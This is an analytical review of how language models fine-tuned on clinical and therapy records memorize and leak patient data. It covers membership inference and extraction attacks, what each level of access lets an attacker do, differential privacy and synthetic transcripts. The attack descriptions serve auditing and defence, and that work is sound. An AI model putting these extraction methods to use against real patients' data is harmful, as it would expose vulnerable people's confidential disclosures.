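| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Suppose someone has messages from 1,000 people, ten of whom were in the training set. With the fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the test would flag all ten, along with about ten people who were not in the set. With the adapter, it would flag about two of the ten and still wrongly flag ten others. Adapters don't always protect this well. On a different collection of news, the same test found 46.7% of the passages used to train a Llama-2 adapter.

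Adapters also reduced memorization in an extraction experiment. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten epochs and used plagiarism software to compare 1,000 generated texts with the training set. When each paper appeared 20 times in the set, the software classed more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's texts as paraphrases of training text. With LoRA adapters, the rate stayed near zero.

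Wang and Li's result is weaker evidence for adapters than it seems, because they started each text from a blank prompt, and an attacker who had the real opening of a text could extract more. They also put the adapter only in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Tan and colleagues found that adapters of equal size stored about 1.5 times as much when placed in the other main layers of a small model, and more than four times as much in those of a larger one. Longer training also matters. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorization after 20 epochs of LoRA.

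Savine trained adapters for Llama-2 for three epochs on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects from published medical literature. Membership inference had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.83, depending on the adapter's size and which attention weights it changed. Larger adapters memorized more, up to a point. Savine also put 16 copies of one report in the training set and prompted the model with the first half. With almost no randomness in token choice, the model completed the report exactly. With more randomness, it matched only a fifth of the ending, but one answer still named the right stomach drug and a class of antidepressants that fitted the case. The model might have inferred these from general medical knowledge, and Savine didn't test that possibility by comparing the results with those for unseen reports.

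Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a model with 7 billion weights can hold at least 10 megabytes of data. Those 80 million bits amount to nearly 70 bits per token if the training data is 77 full-length therapy sessions, but less than 0.2 bits per token if it is 450 million tokens. A small research team may therefore put each patient at greater risk than a large company using the same method. However, ordinary training uses much less than the full capacity. An adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on 2,000 addition problems stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems.

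The training method also affects what a model stores. Tan and colleagues compared training a model to copy the right answers with rewarding it for correct answers it generated itself. With rewards, the model stored none of the planted secrets, because it almost never generated one that could be rewarded. A counselling model trained on ratings of its own replies might likewise retain less of what patients said than one trained to imitate transcripts, but the experiment used a small model and artificial tasks.

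### What each level of access allows

Someone who has a model's weights is best placed to extract memorized text. They can calculate the exact probability of any text and make millions of tries on their own computers, where no company can notice or block them. They can also control how the model chooses tokens. Cooper and colleagues cite a search method that extracts some unlikely passages with roughly as much computation as 20 ordinary tries. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model further. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), chat models that had revealed very little of the copyrighted books in their training data reproduced much more after researchers fine-tuned them on other novels. A company that shares only an adapter file exposes nearly as much as one that shares the full weights, if the recipient can get the base model.

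Some online services report token probabilities without releasing the model's weights. If a service reports them for any text the user submits, the user can measure exposure, run membership inference and calculate how many tries it would take for the model to produce a passage. The methods that compare two models also need the original model or a similar public one, so they are harder to use if the company doesn't disclose which model it started from.

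Most people trying to find a patient's words in a commercial therapy chatbot would have only a chat window, where they can send prompts and read the replies. The company can limit the number of prompts, filter the replies and close suspicious accounts. Membership inference is much harder without the model's token probabilities, and extraction depends on guessing a prompt that makes the model reproduce the text.

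The company has the model's weights, the training transcripts and usually some transcripts it didn't train on, so it can run all of these tests before releasing the model and let an outside auditor repeat them.

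## What models trained on clinical records have leaked

The most direct evidence that a model can repeat patients' records comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2025). In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine: Prevalence, Characteristics, and Implications*, they fine-tuned two language models on the records of 10,000 patients admitted through the emergency department of Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut. They deliberately left in the identifying details to see how many the models would reproduce.

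### The Yale experiment

Each record contained an account of the patient's current illness, its date and some laboratory results, and the models learned to list the diagnoses. The two models, each with 8 billion weights, were Llama-3-Instruct, a general model, and Med-Llama-3, a related model with extra training on medical text. The researchers made ordinary choices that a careful hospital might make, training adapters instead of changing all the weights and stopping when the loss on records outside the training set no longer fell.

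They then gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training record and let it write up to 500 more. The table shows how often the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (about 22 words) of the original record.

| Length of prompt | Llama-3-Instruct, before fine-tuning | After | Med-Llama-3, before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
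| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% | 1.0% | 22.3% |
| 300 tokens | 4.2% | 23.8% | 5.2% | 25.9% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% | 8.8% | 30.5% |

Standard phrases and copying from the prompt probably explain why the untuned models did better with longer prompts. Fine-tuning made matches about four times as common with 500-token prompts and more than 20 times as common with 200-token prompts, so the middle of the table is better evidence of memorization than the 30.5% at the bottom.

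The hospital would have a good reason to train such a model, because fine-tuning raised the share of patients for whom Llama-3-Instruct's top diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%. For Med-Llama-3, Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy and memorization after each pass through the data, or epoch. Memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Accuracy then fell, while the rate of 30-token matches rose from 7.5% to 11.6% by the tenth. Stopping at the seventh epoch therefore avoided some memorization, but avoiding most of it would have meant accepting a less accurate model.

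### What the 3,192 identifiers were

Li and colleagues also searched Llama-3-Instruct's outputs for protected health information with detection software, then checked each hit against the patient's record. They found 3,192 instances in the outputs for the 10,000 records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

This number doesn't reliably show how many patients the model exposed. The researchers' definition includes clinicians' names, and their example of a leaked name is a doctor signing off a report. They also count ages, although Safe Harbor only covers ages over 89. They confirmed that each detail was in the record, but they don't mention excluding details already in the prompt, and a hospital note often gives the patient's age in its first line. They give no count for the untuned model, which could have repeated an age from the prompt just as easily.

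However, they did not try to find the prompts that would extract the most. They left worst-case attacks for later studies, so a determined attacker might extract more than they did.

The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's gender, which isn't on the Safe Harbor list. The other 98 sensitive details they found are more relevant to therapy:

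- 36 were laboratory findings, medications and similar treatment details.
- 34 concerned the family, mostly which relative had supplied the medical history.
- 19 were histories of alcohol, tobacco or drug use.
- 9 were the names or locations of hospitals and doctors.

One of the family details, which the researchers disguised for publication, was about a patient who said she couldn't go on after her father died. Software that removes names and dates would leave that sentence alone. A hospital that had de-identified its records before training would have prevented many of the 3,192 leaks but few of these 98. (The rate would be lower in a random sample, because the researchers picked outputs that resembled the records.)

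### How much of the matching text was boilerplate

Hospital notes contain a lot of standard wording, and a model that reproduces it hasn't revealed anything about a patient. In another part of the same study, Li and colleagues read 400 passages of 50 tokens that a medical model had reproduced from a collection of clinical guidelines, and 192 were the same website disclaimer.

Comparing the fine-tuned models with the untuned ones doesn't fully solve this problem, because fine-tuning also teaches a model Yale's standard phrases. Li's team had about 3,000 other records, which they used to choose the model and measure its accuracy but not to train it. If they had also run the extraction test on those records, as Cooper and colleagues recommend, the difference between the two rates would have shown how much the models remembered about particular patients. The experiment shows that fine-tuning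 made the models reproduce much more of the records, but not how much of that text was personal. Even the names may not be specific to one patient's record, since one radiologist may sign hundreds of reports.

The researchers found a higher rate in Me-LLaMA, a medical model that another team had built by continuing a general model's pretraining on medical literature and hospital notes. The notes included MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. When prompted with only 50 tokens, Me-LLaMA reproduced 30-token runs from MIMIC-III 15.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the general model Llama 2.

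Training a model on new data doesn't reliably remove what it has already memorized. Li and colleagues compared a medical model's output before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the guideline passages the model reproduced before or after fine-tuning, it reproduced 62% to 87% both times, depending on prompt length. A company that pretrained a model on therapy transcripts and then fine-tuned it on examples its clinicians had written would still have to test whether the model reproduces the transcripts.

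### Why an earlier study recovered so little

Four years earlier, Lehman, Jain and colleagues reported a much more reassuring result in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). They took notes from MIMIC-III, put invented names where the real ones had been, and trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on these notes. Then they had it complete sentences of the form "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___" for 27,906 patients whose names appeared in the notes.

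The model ranked a patient's real conditions above others somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61. But ranking conditions by frequency alone scored 0.93. The model's score hardly changed when the researchers put the patient's name in front of every sentence in the notes. The model also couldn't distinguish the names of patients in its training data from other patients' names.

The two studies differ in what the tester already knew. Lehman and colleagues started with a name and tried to learn a diagnosis, whereas Li's team started with up to 500 tokens of the record and tried to get more of it. Nobody has reported whether the Yale models would reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone who had only a name, which is what most patients would care about. This can't be inferred from a high rate of 30-token matches.

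The models are also trained differently. BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides, while Llama learns to continue a passage, which is the same task used in an extraction test. Lehman's team needed a workaround to get BERT to generate text, and warned that models built to generate text might memorize more. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) cites another early study of clinical notes that found less leakage from smaller models and from models like BERT.

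Names were also rare in the Boston notes. Only 0.3% of sentences contained a patient's surname, so BERT had little opportunity to connect a name with an illness. The experiment with a name in every sentence suggests that the rarity of names wasn't the whole explanation, but the researchers still thought notes from another hospital might give a different result.

### Asking for a particular person's details

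More recent tests have tried to recover specific details from models that write text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used real German hospital records, including 26,306 discharge summaries. The researchers fine-tuned seven models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so names appeared in the models' input but not in the text they learned to write. The researchers then gave a model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its most likely continuation was that name.

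The fine-tuned models each produced between 1 and 40 correct names, and in five of the seven cases this was no more than the same model had produced before fine-tuning. A model that hasn't been trained on the summaries can only guess a name or infer it from the context, so most of these correct names aren't evidence of a leak.

Fine-tuning made several of the models more likely to produce names that belonged to someone else in the records. One model with 3 billion weights produced 558 different names of this kind before fine-tuning and 1,236 after. This could reveal who had been a patient, though common names would also match by chance.

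This result makes the 901 names from Yale look less alarming. Szep and colleagues counted a name only if it appeared in exactly the right place, and they ran the same test on the untuned models. The Yale count included any name in a long output that also appeared in the record. Some of the difference may still be real, because the two studies used different models, training and notes.

Szep's team also found that a name's frequency in the summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often a model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training step at least ten times as large. They suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. If so, a therapy model might be more likely to retain "my brother Daniel" from the middle of a story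 than a name at the top of every transcript.

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used data that looks more like a therapy chat. They took medical questions posted on Reddit, gave each poster an invented identity, and had a language model add further exchanges in which the assistant used that identity, for example to edit an e-mail to the person's doctor. They then fine-tuned all 7 billion weights of a model on these conversations.

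The attacker in the test knew a person's name and could see the model's token probabilities. The table shows how often the attacker's best guesses included the right answer.

| Detail | In 5 guesses | In 50 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| E-mail address | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Date of birth | 0.1% | 0.2% |

An attacker with 50 candidates still has to work out which is right, and can guess some e-mail addresses from the name alone. Dates of birth are much harder to guess, and the near-zero rate for them suggests that a stranger who knows only a name would learn little. But an ex-husband would know much more than a name, and Furukawa and Oprea found that even limited knowledge of the person's circumstances could make the attack considerably more successful.

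They made sure that the identifying details appeared in the assistant's replies, much as a therapist's replies repeat what the patient said.

A model can leak a detail that appeared only once in its training data if the attacker has the text that comes just before it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that, in a test outside medicine, two small fine-tuned models correctly completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that had appeared only once.

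### Models of coded health records

Some hospital models train on patient histories written as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of text, and predict what comes next. These models can't repeat what a patient said, but researchers have tested them more carefully than most text models, particularly on how to distinguish memorized patient data from a good medical guess.

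In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave one such model parts of the histories of patients in its training data, with any codes for the sensitive condition removed. They flagged a patient if the model predicted the condition in more than 30% of its attempts. They flagged nobody when the model had only a patient's age. When it had the first 50 codes, they flagged 202 people for a mental health condition. Of those, 72% had one, but the test missed nearly nine in ten of the patients who did.

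A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorized a patient's record. In one case, it predicted HIV after a blood test that often points to HIV, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when given little information besides a history of falls. The researchers treated this as a warning sign. But when they changed the patient's age in follow-up tests, predictions for people of similar ages stayed much the same, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern rather than one person's record.

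Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared a model's output for patients in its training set with its output for other patients, which the Yale experiment did not do. They trained a small model on the coded records of 228,508 patients and prompted it with the beginnings of histories from patients with depression. The model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of its attempts for patients in the training set and 16.8% for patients outside it, so the 16.4% rate is not evidence of a leak.

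In a second version of the data, each patient's history ended with a random label, A or B, which medical knowledge could not help a model predict. The AUC for recovering the label was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, so the model had memorized something, but very little. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients recovered the labels almost perfectly.

Membership inference has been similarly weak on a clinical model that answers questions about coded records. Nemecek and colleagues compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set with 10,000 from outside it and got an AUC of 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside pairs, they identified only 1.5% of the training pairs. Rewording the questions and answers made no difference, so an attacker would learn almost nothing with or without the exact text.

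### What carries over to therapy transcripts

Nobody seems to have published an extraction test on a model trained on real therapy sessions, so any leakage rate for such a model is a guess. The Yale experiment used hospital notes from real patients, and Furukawa and Oprea used conversations with invented identities.

Therapy transcripts contain less boilerplate than hospital notes, which should lower the number of 30-token matches. They are also full of hesitations that are hard to reproduce exactly. But the remaining matches would be more revealing, because more of them would come from patients' own accounts.

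The 98 sensitive details that Li's team found by hand were incidental in hospital records. In therapy they are the main subject.

The size of the training dataset may matter a great deal. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025), a review of privacy in this field, warns that mental health datasets are often small and contain more rare cases. Research collections of real sessions typically cover far fewer people than the 1,000 whose labels Stibbe and colleagues recovered. They deliberately overtrained their model and used codes as its training data, so their result doesn't predict what a university's therapy model would leak. But it adds to the concern that a small research team's model may expose each patient more than a large company's.

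The Yale models' rates rose steeply once the prompt reached 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Someone who has that many consecutive words of a patient's transcript has already seen part of it. A lawyer who has obtained the messages probably has the full transcript and doesn't need the model, but a partner who has photographed a few messages on the patient's phone might learn more from it.

A company could test for such leaks using sessions it already has. It would prompt the model with what a stranger, a partner, or someone with a page of the transcript would know about a patient. It would do this both for patients in the training set and for patients left out of it. Reviewers would have to judge whether the answers revealed anything true about the patient, even in paraphrase. The company should report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average.

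## Differential privacy and synthetic transcripts

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training process produces. The limit applies to any attack on the trained model, including attacks not yet invented, whereas de-identification software removes only the details it recognizes and an extraction test covers only the prompts the tester tries. But the limit can be too loose to give much protection, and a strict one usually makes the model worse. Developers can also train on synthetic transcripts, which avoids most of the privacy problem if no patient's session was used to write them.

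### What the guarantee says

Suppose that a company could train one model on its whole archive and another on the same archive without one patient's records. Private training involves deliberate randomness, so each archive could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires the chances of getting any particular kind of model to be similar in both cases. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

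Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of archives D and D′ that differ by one patient's records, and for every set S of possible models. For example, S could be all the models that complete "After my brother died I couldn't go back to the" with "quarry". Epsilon (ε) limits how much likelier the patient's records can make such a model. Delta (δ) loosens the guarantee for rare events, as *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) explains.

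Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a person's records are in the training set. If ε is 1, nothing the insurer learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above about 2.7% (ignoring δ). If ε is 8, the limit is about 97%, which is hardly a limit. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) reports that people in the field consider an ε of 5 or less, or even 1 or less, a strong guarantee.

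The definition also limits membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data. A test that wrongly flags 1% of outside texts can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% + δ of the training texts. That is 2.7% for an ε of 1 and 55% for an ε of 4. Ilić and colleagues' test identified 99% of the passages used to fine-tune a Llama-2 model without this protection, when all the model's weights were updated.

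Delta (δ) should be well below 1 divided by the number of patients. A process that published each patient's full record with a probability of one in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.00001, even if ε were zero. In an archive of 100,000 patients, it would publish one record on average. The usual training method doesn't fail in this way, but δ should still be that small.

### How private training works

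The usual method changes ordinary training in four steps:

1. The software picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to lower the loss on that example.
2. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and divides by the number of examples.
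4. It uses the result to adjust the weights, and an accounting program updates the total privacy loss so far. Training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the software computes

update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise ]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of a gradient. The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C, so a larger σ gives more privacy.

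Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1. Clipping leaves a routine exchange's gradient of length 0.6 unchanged, but scales the gradient for a patient's account of a death at a quarry from length 8 down to 1. Surprising words produce the largest gradients, so clipping mostly reduces the influence of examples with the most unusual details. The added noise then makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the batch.

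Every use of the records adds to the total privacy loss. In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) trains a medical chatbot in three stages. The chatbot first learns to imitate physicians' replies. A second model then learns to prefer those replies to ones from a language model posing as a non-expert. Finally, the chatbot is trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. All three stages use text from patients' conversations, so Bhujel adds noise in each and sums the three values of ε. A company that reported only the first value would overstate its privacy protection.

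The same problem can arise within one stage. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot called MindChat across several simulated sites. Each site kept its own data and sent only noisy weight changes to a central server. They set ε to 1 for each change a site sent, but training ran for 100 rounds. Simple addition gives an ε of 100 for the whole run. A tighter formula for this kind of noise gives roughly 10, which is still a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1.

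### Why the protected unit must be the patient

Many developers apply the guarantee to each training example, which may be a single message or session. This protects a patient who contributed one session much better than a patient who contributed 30. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, a guarantee of ε per session becomes at most k × ε for a patient with k sessions. The table shows how this total grows when ε is 0.5 per session. The last column is e^ε for the patient's total ε, which is the largest factor by which the patient's records can multiply the probability of any result.

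| Sessions from one patient | ε for the patient, at most | Likelihood ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 33 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 665 |
| 32 | 16 | 8.9 million |

These are realistic numbers of sessions. The 45 patients in one of Pillai and colleagues' trials had about seven each, Ong and colleagues' six patients had about 13 each, and 32 was the average length of treatment in another study. Delta grows too. With 13 sessions, a δ of 0.00001 per session becomes about 0.01 for the patient by the simplest formula. (Chua and colleagues note that tighter formulas exist for the usual training method, so the true figures may be lower.)

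Splitting sessions into pairs of dialogue history and reply makes this worse. If each of the 13 sessions yields 20 pairs and the guarantee covers one pair, the patient contributes 260 examples, and the limit on ε rises to 130. An ε of 0.5 per message would sound strict in a privacy policy but guarantee almost nothing to someone who had written to a therapist for a year.

To limit each patient's influence, the training software can pick patients instead of examples at each step. It averages the gradients from several of a patient's records and clips that average, so a patient with 1,000 messages has no more influence than one with ten. Chua and colleagues tested this on e-mails from the energy company Enron. Half of the senders contributed at most two e-mails, but one contributed 5,049. They got the best results by joining all of a person's text and drawing random chunks from it, which would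 also suit a long course of therapy.

Protecting each sender made the model worse at predicting e-mails. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 18.6 without noise to 28.3 with an ε of 8 and 33.4 with an ε of 1. The model was a small version of GPT-2, so a newer model's predictions might worsen less.

The number of patients matters a great deal because the software divides the noise by the batch size. Suppose a developer trains an adapter with 530,000 weights and sets both C and σ to 1. The noise has a length of about 728 (the square root of 530,000) before it is divided. Dividing by a batch of 20 patients reduces that to 36, and dividing by 20,000 reduces it to 0.04, while the useful part of the update can't be longer than 1. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, so training can still work when the noise is somewhat larger than the useful part. Even so, a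 university team with 67 patients probably couldn't train a useful model with patient-level protection, though Talkspace might well be able to.

### What differential privacy leaves out

The definition compares an archive with and without one patient's records, so it doesn't cover facts about the patient in someone else's records. If the laid-off nurse's sister sees a therapist on the same platform and spends several sessions talking about the nurse's breakdown, those sessions would stay in the archive when the nurse's records were removed. The company could instead compare the archive with and without a whole family's records, but it often won't know which patients are related.

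The guarantee extends to people whom only one patient mentions. If Kevin, the nurse's partner, appears only in her sessions, he gets the same protection as she does. But if 20 employees use their company's free therapy and all complain about the same manager, the limit on ε for facts about that manager is 20 times as high.

A model trained with differential privacy can also learn general patterns that reveal something about a patient. If it learns that people who lose their jobs often hide it from their parents, someone who knows about the nurse's layoff may guess that she hid it from hers. The model would have learned the pattern without her records, so differential privacy doesn't count the guess as a leak.

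It also does nothing to protect the stored transcripts, or to satisfy a patient who objects to the company using their sessions at all.

### The cost in accuracy

*How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) gives the clearest clinical comparison. It tests three private methods of training models with 1 billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a collection of Boston hospital records. The first method trains the model directly with clipping and noise. The second privately trains a larger model, uses it to write synthetic notes, and trains the small model on those notes. The third, distillation, adds another private model that estimates how likely each diagnosis is for each synthetic note, and the small model learns to copy those estimates. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

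| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private training | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Private synthetic notes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Distillation | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

An ordinary adapter trained without noise scored 0.52, so even the best private model scored more than a third lower. The loss was smaller for coronary artery disease, one of the most common diagnoses, where F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.67. Private models generally did worse on rarer diagnoses, which is hard to avoid because private training limits what a model can learn from a few people. A therapy model trained this way might handle everyday anxiety well but respond badly to someone with an unusual disorder.

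The measured gain in privacy was small. Dufour and Duncan's membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.57 against the ordinary adapter and 0.49 to 0.51 against the private models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, the attack used only the model's predicted diagnoses, and AUC is an average, so it is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed patients, whom the formal guarantee also covers. That guarantee applied to each note, so patients with several notes had weaker protection.

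This experiment probably overstates how much performance a company with better resources would lose to differential privacy. The models read only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about a sixth of the average length, and the researchers trained each model only once. Assigning codes is also a different task from conducting a conversation.

Xue and colleagues did test dialogue, but their privacy results are less encouraging. They trained on synthetic Chinese counselling sessions at two simulated sites and ran three membership inference attacks. Adding noise barely weakened the most successful attack, which had an AUC of 0.74 without noise and 0.72 with ε set to 1 per round. Setting ε to 3, 5 or 7 gave almost the same result. The attack may partly have picked up differences in topic or style between the two sets of dialogues, which noise wouldn't remove.

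### Transcripts written without patients' records

A synthetic transcript can't reveal a patient's secrets if no patient's records were used to make it, unless the model that wrote it had already memorized them. But a transcript can be called synthetic and still be based on real people's accounts. To create MindChat's training dialogues, Xue and colleagues started from about 11,000 descriptions of real people's problems on two public counselling websites, rather than from therapy sessions, and had a language model clean up and expand them.

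*Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Tahir, 2024) used wholly invented patients. A program picked each patient's age, job, symptoms, family background and personality at random. A 405-billion-parameter model then wrote 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for each of 58 patients. The sessions followed the usual phases of treatment, and the model carried a summary of each session into the next. Tahir fine-tuned three small models on these transcripts and had each one treat five patients played by another language model.

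Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the sessions on a modified Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale with a maximum score of 110. The fine-tuned models scored 11.33 points higher on average than the standard versions.

| Model | Standard version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 67.9 |

Tahir's results weaken the companies' case for using real sessions. Talkspace and SonderMind both say their fine-tuned models showed better therapy skills in tests. Tahir's models improved by about a fifth on the modified scale without using any patient's words, with some of the largest gains in guided discovery (questions that help patients reach their own conclusions). The tests differ too much to compare the size of the gains, but a higher score on such a scale doesn't show that a company needed its patients' transcripts.

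It also doesn't show that real patients would get better, because the patients were simulated. Nobody has validated the modified scale or the use of an AI rater with it. Synthetic CBT transcripts also contain many agendas and homework assignments, which raise scores on the scale. The fine-tuned models still had trouble keeping to the agenda, exploring problems in depth and staying coherent in long sessions.

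*Hybrid Training Approaches for LLMs* (Zhezherau and Yanockin, 2024) compares a model fine-tuned on a mixture of "real" and synthetic therapy sessions with one fine-tuned on the "real" sessions alone. The "real" sessions were role-plays from a video website, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training on real patients' transcripts. The model trained on the mixture scored 8.64 for empathy, the one trained on role-plays alone scored 7.32, and the original model scored 8.48. Training on role-plays alone lowered the model's empathy score, which suggests that staged sessions are not automatically a good substitute for real ones. No published study seems to have trained the same model on real therapy and on synthetic therapy and tested both versions with actual users.

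*How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) compared 200 real sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma, with 200 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Speakers took turns in much the same way in both, but the average turn was 69 words long in the real sessions and 23 in the synthetic ones. Real turns also varied far more in length. Real patients sometimes talk for several minutes without stopping, which the synthetic patients almost never did.

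The synthetic therapists also made mistakes that a layperson might miss. In prolonged exposure, a patient describes the trauma in detail while the therapist regularly asks them to rate their distress. In one synthetic session, the therapist interrupted the account to praise the patient's insight, which sounds kind but disrupts the treatment. Other synthetic therapists told part of the story for the patient, let the patient avoid the painful part, or handled the distress ratings badly.

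BN and colleagues also report statistical tests comparing synthetic and real sessions on ten features of the therapy, but they misread very small p-values as evidence that the sessions matched. In these tests, a small p-value is evidence of a difference. The results therefore show that the two sets differed on seven of the ten features, including emotional engagement and how therapists dealt with avoidance.

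Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but more recent work still finds gaps. *CounselTraj* (2026) compares synthetic counselling with role-plays by human counsellors and finds that synthetic clients often explain their whole situation at the start instead of revealing it gradually. A chatbot trained on these dialogues has few examples of clients who take weeks to mention a problem such as drinking. *CounselTraj* proposes learning the typical order of conversational moves from the role-plays, then using it to guide longer synthetic dialogues. This could make synthetic sessions more realistic without using any patient's story.

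*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) finds that synthetic conversations contain too much clinical detail, such as the severity of depression, and too little about people's backgrounds and lives. A company that tests its de-identification software on synthetic transcripts could therefore overestimate how well the software works, because the transcripts contain fewer of the details about jobs and family that help identify real patients.

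### Synthetic text from a model trained on real records

A company could instead fine-tune a model on real sessions, have it write new ones, and release only those. No synthetic session would belong to a particular patient, but the model could still repeat what it had memorized.

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone who sees only the synthetic text can tell what was in the original data. The researchers planted texts in two public datasets, usually repeating each one, then fine-tuned a model on the data and used it to generate synthetic versions. The attacker either looked for synthetic passages similar to a planted text, or fitted a simple word-prediction model to the synthetic data and checked the probability it assigned to the planted text. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news.

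Releasing only the synthetic text is still much safer than releasing the model. A planted text had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed to an attacker who saw only the synthetic text as to one who could query the model for probabilities.

Very strange texts leaked little, because the model rarely wrote anything like them. The texts that leaked most had an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. Many things patients say have this form, such as "I've been feeling anxious since" followed by an event that happened to nobody else. A company that tests for leaks by planting random codes could miss leaks of this kind.

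Xin and colleagues estimate that 48% of the information in a set of medical exam questions was still available after a fine-tuned GPT-2 replaced them with synthetic versions. Their method also counts facts that match by coincidence, so 48% isn't the share the model memorized. With differential privacy, the figure fell to 8–10%.

But the private notes did not improve another model's score on the exam questions. It answered 44% correctly with no notes, 41% with private notes written at an ε of 3, and 61% with the ordinary synthetic notes. One private note also contradicted itself, listing no abnormalities on examination and then describing tenderness and a growth in the abdomen.

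An ε of 1,024, which provides practically no privacy guarantee, gave 42%. A stricter guarantee therefore can't explain most of the damage, which may come from the training method or the old, small model. *SynBench* (2025) has a similar result for classifying biomedical text. A classifier scored 71.7 when trained on the real text and 3.8 to 7.1 when trained on private synthetic text generated with AUG-PE. With AUG-PE's privacy limit turned off, the classifier still scored only 11.0.

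Anything a privately trained model writes carries the same privacy guarantee as the model, so a company could publish the synthetic transcripts or train on them repeatedly without further privacy loss. This will be useful if private synthetic text improves. For now, a developer who wants synthetic transcripts would do better to have a strong general model write them without patients' records and have therapists correct them.

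### Cheaper measures

Several simpler steps reduce memorization without making any formal promise.

Removing duplicates takes little effort and should come first, because repetition makes a model memorize much more. A company should delete repeated files and avoid training on a session's opening again for each later reply. But text-matching software won't detect a story that a patient has told in different words in 12 sessions.

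Training for fewer epochs also reduces memorization, but in the Yale experiment, stopping early enough to avoid most of it would have made the model less accurate. A company with a large archive could make one pass over more sessions instead of several passes over fewer.

A filter on the chatbot's answers can block any long run of words that also appears in the training transcripts. It won't catch a paraphrase, and a short fact such as "her brother Daniel drowned" may be too common a phrase to block. The filter also requires the company to keep the transcripts or a searchable fingerprint of them. If the chatbot visibly refuses to finish a sentence, the refusal can confirm to an attacker that the sentence came from a real session.

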